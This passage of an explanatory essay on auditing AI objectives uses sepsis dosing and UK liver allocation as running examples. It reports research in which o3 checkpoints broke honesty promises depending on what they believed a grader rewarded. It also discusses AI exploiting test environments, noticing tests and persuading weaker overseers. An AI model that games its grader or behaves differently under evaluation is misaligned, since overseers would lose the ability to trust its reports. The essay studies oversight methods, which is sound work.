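where R is how often the model uses style f. A positive gap means that it sides with the grader. The researchers put the grader and the users in conflict because an earlier version of the test, which described the preferences of only one party, gave misleading results. A model that wanted to please its developers, for example, would assume that they shared whatever preference the documents described. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test.

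They first checked the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership on whether honesty or completing the task mattered more:

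| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward. The tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, on average, across 14 sets of programming tasks, though the strength of the trend varied. These results do not describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested.

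A sepsis system could develop a similar fault if its developers trained it on doctors' ratings of its recommendations. It might learn to recommend doses that look right to a doctor, which would usually also be good doses. An auditor would not discover the difference by reading the written objective or testing the system on ordinary cases, and the system would be most dangerous in the kinds of cases that doctors most often get wrong.

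### What no audit can guarantee

Even with better methods, auditors will not be able to distinguish between some objectives, because they lead to identical choices in every situation an auditor can present. The difference may still matter later, when the system meets a situation that the auditor did not think of.

Computer scientists have also proved that checking an AI's behaviour in every possible situation is very hard in general. Großmann surveys these results. For a common type of neural network, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, so 50 units have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. In the worst case, a checker may have to work through a large share of them.

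For systems that can run any computer program, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no method can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) derives this from Rice's theorem, which covers every non-trivial property of what programs do. If someone had a perfect safety checker, they could use it to find out whether any computer program Q ever finishes. They would build a dosing system that runs Q first, recommends a lethal dose if Q finishes, and otherwise recommends nothing. The checker would classify this system as unsafe exactly when Q finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine whether every program finishes, so a perfect safety checker cannot exist.

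Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no checker for very general systems can be infallible, complete and practical at once. He also proves that no method can determine in general whether a safe system will stay safe after it modifies itself. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that the same barriers remain even if one tolerates a small margin of error.

### Why auditing a restricted system still works

These proofs all concern a method that must work for every system of some broad kind, including systems built to defeat it, whereas a hospital needs to check only one system. Großmann doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in general, but accepts that the results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

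Suppose a sepsis program sorts patients into 1,000 groups and assigns one of 25 doses to each. Its entire behaviour is a list of 1,000 recommendations, which a team of doctors could read in full. If its objective is a written formula with known weights, an auditor can calculate how the formula ranks any two outcomes, as in the example of survival and independence.

Even when a neural network is too complicated to list in this way, researchers can prove things about it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes the usual form, which is a proof that for every input in a certain range, the output stays within certain limits. A hospital might ask for proof that the network never recommends the highest vasopressor level for a patient whose average blood pressure is above 90. The proof would cover every such patient, including those no test had tried. Researchers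 have held an annual competition for verification tools since 2020, but networks with more than a few million units remain difficult to verify.

A proof like this has to start from a precise statement, and nobody can yet write "does what the patient would want" as a range of numbers. So a proof can rule out particular disasters, but it can't yet show that the objective is good. To judge the objective, auditors still depend on less certain evidence from proxies, choices and searches for hidden aims. Such evidence can be enough to act on. Obermeyer and colleagues found a serious fault in the cost algorithm without a proof, and helped to reduce it.

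A hospital can make the audit easier by restricting what the system may do. It can put a short program between the AI and the infusion pump that blocks any dose above a set limit. Engineers can verify this program completely even if they cannot verify the AI. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such shields sacrifice generality or precision, but a system that only recommends doses needs little generality. The hospital can also refuse automatic updates, so the system on the ward stays the one the auditors examined. Each new version will need another audit, because even a little further training can change what a model optimises.

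## Whose values should the objective be compared with?

Once auditors know what an AI optimises, they need a standard to judge it by. For the cost algorithm this was easy, because the health systems had said they wanted to reach the patients with the greatest medical needs. For a dose in intensive care, auditors could choose from at least four standards. They could use the doctor's priorities, since she is responsible for the result, but the physicians in the mock intensive-care room chose widely varying doses for the same patient. They could use the patient's, since he has to live with the outcome, but he may be unconscious, and then his family has to guess what he would want. The hospital may have a written policy, which is the same for everyone but can be vague or out of date. The public's values matter too, especially when treating one patient means turning another away.

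For most treatment decisions, the patient's values have the strongest claim, because the patient has the most to gain or lose. This doesn't settle whose values to use when patients compete for something scarce, such as a donated organ.

### Three patients and one liver

The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three goals that the National Health Service (NHS) considered for sharing out donated livers. A liver could go to the sickest patient (need), to the one who would live longest afterwards (utility), or to the one who would gain the most extra life (benefit). The charity notes that these goals can't all have an equal say because "they would each pick a different person". Here is an invented example, in which the predictions are exact:

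| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years with one | Gain | Gain within the first five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 0.25 | 5 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Ruth | 4 | 16 | 12 | 1 |
| Sam | 1 | 14 | 13 | 4 |

Need favours Paul, utility favours Ruth and benefit favours Sam. The candidate standards could easily conflict. All three patients want the liver. Paul's doctor may think that keeping him alive this winter matters most. The public, who donate the livers, may want each one to last as long as possible, which would mean giving this one to Ruth. The NHS chose benefit as its policy, so under that policy the liver should go to Sam.

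### Finding out what people value

Researchers usually ask people to choose between pairs of cases, then fit weights to their choices, much as an auditor can do with an AI. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) notes that this approach is popular in research on kidney allocation. Choices alone don't reveal people's reasons, so the study also included interviews with participants as they worked through three pairs.

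People can also set the weights directly. The US transplant network plans to replace its priority classes with a points system, and OPTN (2024) asked the public to comment on the plan for livers. An institution may not know what weights its existing rules imply. OPTN (2023) therefore examined how the rules ranked candidates for livers in 2021 and estimated whether a points system could reproduce those rankings.

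A third method is for groups to deliberate, so that people hear objections before they settle on an answer. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe how public participation in designing a US kidney-matching algorithm uncovered flaws its developers had not anticipated. The process took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in use.

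### Asking the same question twice

All these methods assume that people's values stay the same long enough to measure. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, using imaginary kidney patients. In the larger of their two experiments, participants chose which of two patients should get the only kidney. They saw 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in traits such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order. The researchers analysed responses from the 52 people who had answered at least half of the questions.

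On three easy pairs, more than 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and individuals almost never changed their answers. On three hard pairs, people departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants were consistent on all six pairs. Haste doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds on average for one pair, compared with 9.1 for their usual answer). They could also take back a choice before confirming it, and did so less than 2% of the time. On the hard pairs, people were least consistent when their own estimated weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores.

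If someone departs from her usual answer 13% of the time, asking her once gives a misleading result 13% of the time. Asking her three times and taking the majority answer would reduce this to about 5%, provided she answers afresh each time, but repetition would not help if she were evenly torn.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study, in which 404 people completed three to five sessions. People changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time on average, and most often on pairs with many trade-offs. Weights fitted separately to each session showed that some people relied increasingly on the one or two features they cared about most. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. An auditor would want to use the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second,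 but Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which it was.

This matters for any AI trained on such choices. When the researchers trained a model on part of each person's answers and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

Both studies used lay people and hypothetical patients, and lasted only days or weeks. More than 1,400 people started the second study, and those who kept coming back may not be typical. The studies are better evidence of whether people answer consistently than of whether they have thought their answers through, since someone can give the same careless answer every time. Auditors could compare people's choices with their own accounts of what matters to them, and ask about any mismatch.

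*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) found that models of individuals predicted kidney-allocation choices better than a model of the group. A single set of weights that combines everyone's answers may therefore describe few people well.

### The UK's liver score

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, introduced a national system for livers in March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says it expected the system to increase the years of life gained from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. It applies to livers from donors who died from a brain injury, about half of the total. For most adults on the list, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score from 28 facts about the donor and the patient, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The score is

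(expected survival with this liver, up to five years) − (expected survival without it, up to five years).

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues built the score by fitting one statistical model to survival on the waiting list and another to survival after a transplant. They then simulated how livers would have been allocated under each model and under the combined score. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers chose five years because data for that period were readily available and data from longer follow-up were not.

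Because of this limit, Paul would get the liver under the score, although Sam gains the most life overall, and Ruth's 12 extra years count as one (see the last column of the table). Attia and colleagues found a similar pattern when they modelled the score in 2024 using data from a Scottish transplant unit. For patients aged 60 or over, the score's median prediction was 263 days of survival without a transplant and 1,599 with one. For those aged 25 to 49, it was 861 days and 1,573 days. The five-year limit is about 1,826 days, so the two groups look almost the same after a transplant. The older group's predicted benefit was nearly twice as large, although their liver disease was no more severe on standard measures.

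Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although it was supposed to improve on the old system by also considering survival after the transplant. They quote a patient group's 2015 warning that the five-year limit would underestimate the benefit to younger people. BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Before 2018 the gap was about 40 days, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*.

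NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system is saving lives. Its own *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives some support to the claim about saving lives. Before the change, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Afterwards the share ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly. Attia and colleagues also note that death rates became more equal across age groups. The score therefore looks much better to someone who cares most about deaths on the waiting list than to someone who cares most about years of life.

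An auditor could have found the problem with the five-year limit without settling that disagreement, because one of the service's stated aims was more years of life and the limit left out any years after the fifth.

The score's predictions were also faulty. Narayanan and colleagues report that the original score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. In the first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. A reader's comment below their article cites a defence by Raj and colleagues, who say that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

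It later held a formal review, and seven patient groups asked it in a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), to consider quality of life and years of life beyond the limit. The draft recommendations, described in PSC Support's *NLOS* (September 2025), include a score based on need that also takes account of quality of life, no use of age as an unadjusted factor, an appeals process and a tool people can use to calculate scores. The draft would therefore change the goal from benefit to need, not just count more years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) shows that its statisticians were still studying the effects of the recommendations in November. A month later, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation.

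The same service has since changed its rules for hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children had ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and had waited five times longer. After pressure from doctors and families, the service announced on 2 December that children would get much higher priority from the following week.

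### Auditing without settling the weights

People who disagree about the right objective may still agree about the decision. If the score counted survival up to H years instead of five, Paul would get the liver for any H below 5.75, and Sam for any H above it. One reviewer might want to count ten years and another thirty, but both would choose Sam because they agree that H should be more than 5.75.

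The doctor can do the same with the two sepsis treatments described earlier. Treatment A is better for survival, and B is better for living independently. A is the right choice only for a patient whose weight on survival is above 6/7, or about 0.86.

She can describe the two treatments to the patient's family and, instead of asking them for a number, ask whether he would accept 5 more chances in 100 of dying in return for 30 more chances in 100 of living independently. If they are confident that he would, his weight on survival is below 0.86. A system that recommends A is then using the wrong objective for him, whatever his exact weight on survival.

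The kidney studies suggest that answers will be least reliable when his weight is close to the point where A and B score equally. A mistake there also makes little difference by his own standards. With a weight of 0.9, A scores only 0.015 higher than B, whereas with a weight of 0.5, B scores 0.125 higher than A.

The line also depends on the predictions, which may be wrong:

| B's real chance of survival | A is better only if the weight on survival is above |
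|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | No weight is high enough |

If the prediction for B is 5 points too low, B is at least as good as A whatever the patient values. If it is 5 points too high, a patient with a weight of 0.8 should switch from B to A. Before a long discussion about values, the doctor should check whether a plausible error in the predictions would change which option is better for the patient.

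### When a break-even line is not enough

A line between two treatments is useful only if the calculation includes everything that matters. The liver score leaves out what patients go through while they wait. In testimonies published by PSC Support, one patient describes constant itching that made sleep almost impossible, and another had planned how to end their life if it got any worse. No choice of H would have made the score account for this suffering. In the sepsis example, treatment B might require an extra month on a ventilator, which the patient dreads. The doctor should ask the patient what else would matter to him before asking which side of the line he is on.

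Auditors should treat some considerations as limits that rule out options before anyone compares scores. If a patient who understands the consequences refuses a treatment, a better chance of survival doesn't entitle the doctor to give it anyway. Weighing everything can also disadvantage people in ways that many would reject. Narayanan and colleagues note that when algorithms adjust years of life for their quality, disabled people get lower priority. But strict limits have drawbacks too. OPTN explains that under the US priority classes, even a very urgent patient may not move ahead of someone in a higher class.

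The method also doesn't settle which option to choose when people's weights fall on different sides of the line. Suppose that 60 people give survival a weight of 0.95 and 40 give it 0.6. The average weight, 0.81, favours B, but A would win a vote by 60 to 40. Both calculations are correct. Tzeng and Dignum describe combining values as a problem of social choice, which optimisation alone can't solve. In one of the pairs that Boerstler and colleagues used, 53% of answers favoured one patient and 47% the other. An auditor should report a split like that rather than an average that hides it.

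When the choice affects only one patient, the objective should be compared with his values alone, even if most people would choose differently.

### Can people state their values in advance?

A value audit assumes that someone can say what the objective should be before the AI applies it. The kidney study supports this assumption for clear cases, since participants agreed almost completely on the easy pairs and kept to their answers. Writing an objective down also exposes it to criticism. Narayanan and colleagues criticise the liver score but accept that precise rules make ethical debate possible. Before 2018, doctors at each transplant centre chose among their own patients, and it would have been much harder to show that they were undervaluing the young.

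Others argue that people form their values partly by making decisions. Keswani and colleagues cite research suggesting that preferences largely take shape as people choose, and some of their own participants may have been discovering what they cared about. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and AI rather than a match with a fixed target. On this view, a patient's statement from last year is weak evidence of what he would want tonight, and auditors need to keep asking people what they value.

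This is convincing for hard and unfamiliar choices, but it makes audits harder. If a family works out what the patient would want while looking at the AI's recommendation, the recommendation may influence their answer and so make the AI appear to match his values. The doctor can reduce this risk by asking the family about his priorities before she mentions the recommended dose. If the family later changes its mind, she can ask what new consideration changed it.

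A third view is that a fair procedure matters more than an objective that matches people's values. People who will never agree on who should get a liver may still accept a decision if they had a say in the rules and can challenge the result. Narayanan and colleagues think health systems should adopt rules that maximise total benefit only after a democratic process, not because such rules are easy to calculate. They describe Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who found out by accident that an algorithm would decide whether she got a liver. When she asked the NHS for an explanation, it repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Her doctors could not override the score, and she had no way to appeal. Those would be serious faults even if the score had measured benefit perfectly.

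But an open procedure can still produce a bad objective. The patient group sent its 2015 warning through official channels, three years before the score came into use, and the five-year limit went ahead anyway. Consultation let patients speak, but it did not oblige anyone to act on what they said or explain why not. An appeals process could create that obligation, though only if patients know enough to use it. PSC Support argues that patients must first be able to see and understand their own scores.

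## Do the checks work when the AI knows more than the person checking?

A patient's family can say what he would want without knowing any medicine. Checking the dose takes expertise, and so far the doctor has known roughly as much about sepsis as the system advising her. If the system knows far more than she does, she can check its advice only where checking it takes less knowledge than producing it.

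### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the most favourable case. Every step in a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check the steps one at a time. This requires no understanding of the idea behind the proof, even if finding the proof took great ingenuity.

According to OpenAI's summer 2026 announcement, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of computing. The model then wrote out each argument in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. In September OpenAI released a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to put the solution into Lean, which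 took OpenAI 17 hours. The estimate assumes 40 hours for a textbook page and 20 times as long for a page of research (166 × 40 × 20).

A successful check guarantees that the statement written in Lean is true, but someone still has to make sure it is the statement people care about. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean differs from the one in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

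OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes. This dispute is about the statement being proved, so a mathematician can settle it by reading a few definitions instead of more than a thousand pages, but a layperson can't settle it at all.

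Without a formal version, readers have to judge the argument themselves. OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts in October and warned that some of those without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. AI can help readers check proofs too. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller models could check proofs about as well as leading ones if each prompt asked for one narrow kind of check.

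### Checks with a known chance of finding an error

A person can also rely on partial checks, provided she knows how likely they are to expose a false claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when such checks are enough. One of its examples is an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 200 requirements and breaks one. An organiser who checks a requirement at random has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the conflict, however persuasive the AI is. To be 95% sure of finding it, she would need about 600 independent random checks, so she might as well check all 200.

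Some tests are far more efficient because they are likely to catch any error. Suppose an AI multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and reports the result C. In Freivalds' method, the checker picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes much less work than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C fails at least half the time. If the checker repeats the test five times with a new random list each time, a wrong C passes all five at most once in 32 times.

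But people make mistakes when they check. If the checker gets each round right 97% of the time, a correct answer will pass five rounds in a row about 86% of the time (0.97⁵), and twenty in a row only about 54%. More checks protect the checker from false claims but also make her reject more true ones. Zhang and colleagues' procedure accepts a claim once it has passed enough checks, and rejects it if time runs out first.

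A doctor can confirm the facts an AI cites for a dose, but nobody knows how often an AI cites correct facts for a wrong dose, so the doctor can't tell how much those facts support the dose. Advice on strategy, policy and rare crises is even harder to check. A government can't run the same crisis twice to compare two plans, its opponents may react to whichever it chooses, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the plan succeeded.

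### When only other AIs can judge a plan

In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) argue that military commanders will find AI advice hardest to understand where it is most valuable. AI can search more possibilities than people can and learn without copying them, so its best plans will break the rules of thumb that officers use to judge plans. They cite the Go program AlphaGo, whose move 37 in a game against the champion Lee Sedol first looked like a mistake to experts. Any explanation simple enough for a commander to follow in time may have little to do with how the AI reached its plan.

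This is plausible, but a plan that is hard to understand isn't always hard to verify. A computer can check some of the new proofs that mathematicians struggle to read. Move 37 could also be judged by the outcome of the game, which AlphaGo won. Hill and Blair's historical example, Ulysses Grant's march on Vicksburg without a supply line in 1863, is famous partly because it worked. A commander who hears an equally strange plan has to consider how many such plans fail.

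One proposal is to replace explanation with agreement. Commanders would receive a recommendation only when several independently built AIs agreed on it, just as artillery crews fire only when independent calculations of the aim match. If the AIs disagreed, a person would look for the cause, much as gunners correct their aim after seeing where the first shell lands.

The comparison with gunnery is imperfect because a missed shell shows the gunners where the target is relative to their aim, whereas two conflicting plans show only that at least one AI isn't recommending the best plan. Requiring agreement may also screen out the plans that Hill and Blair hope to use. If three AIs each have an independent 30% chance of finding a brilliant plan, all three will find it only 2.7% of the time. They are more likely to agree on a conventional plan, which the commander could have judged without them.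 The commander could instead ask the other AIs to assess a plan that one of them has found, but they may share that AI's blind spots.

How much agreement is worth depends on whether the AIs make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers to 400 prompts. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. This is what that means for two AIs that are each wrong 8% of the time:

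| | Independent errors | Errors together 7.7 times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which they disagree | 14.7% | 6.1% |
| Share of one AI's errors that the other contradicts | 92% | 38% |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong | 0.8% | 5.3% |

Agreement still lowers the chance of error from 8% to about 5%. But a commander who assumed independence would expect less than 1%, and most of the errors would never reach a person.

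Buying models from different companies doesn't solve this. On the same prompts, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

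Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because forecasters who correctly give every fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors. But Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that the models also share avoidable mistakes.

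Combining models can still remove many errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. The paper also notes that a vote can't correct a mistake in the specification that all the versions follow. Several sepsis programs could agree on a dose because they all learned from misaligned records or all measure success only by survival.

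Hossain and colleagues found that weaker models' errors are more independent. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. Majority votes of this mixed group were right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of prompts, about safety, the mixed group was right more often (71.3% compared with 68.0%). A hospital or an army would have to measure shared errors on cases from its own field with known answers, and hardly any such cases exist for rare crises.

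### Good arguments and persuasive ones

A decision-maker who can't assess a plan directly might assess the arguments about it instead. In *Human arguments and AI control*, on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks whether people could tell good actions from bad ones from the explanations an AI gives, if it chooses those explanations to be as compelling as possible. He also asks whether an AI might reach sound conclusions that it can't justify to someone who knows less.

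A person who knows less than the AI may not be able to spot its mistakes. Early in 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems. In the organisers' own trial, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Models have improved a great deal since, but a layperson reading those ten proofs could not have picked out the two correct ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on written legal questions. Models whose answers seemed more relevant tended to be less correct, and only about half of the legal rules they cited were the right ones.

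Christiano suggests studying the problem using human experts who don't care about the truth and a layperson who controls their rewards. The layperson could ask one expert to make a recommendation and another to argue against it, then reward whichever was more persuasive. AI researchers call the version with two AIs "debate" and compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer.

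In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested AI debate and arguments from a single AI on people recruited online. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, in three rounds of up to 100 words each. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

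People did better when they heard both sides, but they still scored only about eight percentage points above chance, and some of the improvement came from starting below chance. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when groups voted after the debate and more confident people's votes counted for more.

Debate helped AI judges less, and it made some much less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Listening to a single adviser lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus through discussion, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, whereas panels of seven that drew on different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because discussion can lower accuracy, anyone who follows Hill and Blair's proposal should record each AI's answer before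 the AIs see one another's.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when an AI critic helps a weaker AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and the judge then decided whether the solution was right. Neither model had to defend a view it didn't hold. In three of five combinations of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than under consultancy, where there is no critic, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The judge improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference.

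The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the two combinations where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often stopped checking once it had read the critic's opinion. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. The tasks also suited checking, because a critic can name an input that makes a program fail and the judge can work through that input. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement.

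The doctor could use this with little effort by asking a second model, free to agree or disagree, to assess the recommended dose. She could look up an objection such as "creatinine has doubled since this morning", but if the objection rested on a subtle reading of the research, she would have a second opinion she couldn't check. Elasky and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Engels and colleagues, in which debate did best among four tests of oversight, but success in all four declined as the overseen AI grew stronger relative to its overseer.

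### Trusting the record instead

People already rely on experts they can't follow, such as surgeons and pilots, partly because of their records. Forecasting contests apply this to AI. A contestant gives a probability p that something will happen, and the organisers later record the outcome o as 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. One common score, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where lower is better. If the real probability is q, the expected score is

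q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p = q. Contestants therefore do best by reporting what they really believe, and nobody has to understand how they arrived at it.

By this standard, AI is now about as good as the best people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer contest on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a separate comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

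This record is evidence, and it is hard to fake because the events hadn't happened when the forecasts were made. But it comes from contests, which need questions that resolve soon and often enough to produce a score. Metaculus says its spring contest had 297 scored questions about events due between January and May 2026.

Forecasts of a catastrophe with a 1% probability are hard to score. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 30 independent events of this kind a 1% chance, which is correct, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. There is about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster scores slightly better. Someone deciding whether to risk a catastrophe would badly want to know which forecaster was right, because their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

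Recommendations also depend on predicting what will happen if a decision-maker chooses one option instead of another, while contests test predictions of what will happen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing AI on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a nuclear crisis.

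A good record can also become unreliable when conditions change. Astral Codex Ten notes that top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. One miss at 5% proves little, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. They usually start from how often similar things happened in the past, which works badly when the past is a poor guide, as it often is in rare crises.

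Even a perfect forecasting record wouldn't show what an adviser aims for. An AI that has learned to please its grader will forecast honestly while someone scores its forecasts, so its record is weak evidence of how it will advise in a crisis where nobody scores its advice.

### What greater capability does to each check

A more capable AI makes fewer factual errors and writes better critiques of other AIs, which makes asking for reasons more useful. But it also writes more convincing defences of wrong answers and can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Every fact the doctor checks may be correct, leaving errors only in the judgments she can't check.

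A more capable AI can build a better digital twin and search it more thoroughly for failures. But if the same AI chooses the dose, it will also be better at exploiting the twin's flaws, and perhaps at noticing that it is being tested. An independent twin and real measurements therefore matter more as the AI improves.

An AI's greater knowledge affects the value audit differently, because knowing more medicine doesn't make it the authority on what a patient wants. The patient and his family keep that role however capable the AI becomes, but they lose the ability to judge the outcomes for themselves. If only the AI can predict what life would be like after a new treatment, they have to rely on its description, and a slightly more optimistic one could change their answer. If auditors use stronger AI to search for hidden objectives, somebody has to audit that AI as well.

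### Deferring to an adviser or refusing its advice

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humans should eventually stop checking each decision. On this view, AI could become wiser, kinder and faster than human decision-makers, who would then do more harm by keeping control than by giving it up. The essay compares the handoff to voters giving power to representatives. Its conditions for the handoff include stable preferences, success with lower-stakes decisions such as running a company, and strong evidence that the AI has no hidden aims.

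If an adviser has proved better than the person it advises, overruling it whenever its advice seems strange will make results worse on average. The physicians in the mock intensive-care room stopped 29% of the safe doses. They would presumably stop more if the doses were better than their own but harder to understand.

How strong a record would justify deferring depends on what is at stake. Suppose that following the advice brings a gain G over the alternative if it is right and a loss L if it is wrong. Following it is worthwhile on average if it is right with a probability above

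L / (L + G).

If the loss is 100 times the gain, the advice has to be right more than 99% of the time. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300 similar cases without a failure, or about 3,000 if the loss is 1,000 times the gain. An AI's record of running companies would count towards these totals only if those decisions resemble the one at hand, and Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand AI decisions that nobody has faced before.

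This is the strongest of several reasons to refuse advice one can't check. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that trusted AI advisers could help countries coordinate on dangers such as uncontrolled AI development, but his doubts include the difficulty of validating their advice, flattery, bias from the companies that build them and a gradual loss of human control. Leading models also share errors, so many governments or hospitals that defer to them could make the same mistake at once, whereas a person who overrules good advice usually affects one case.

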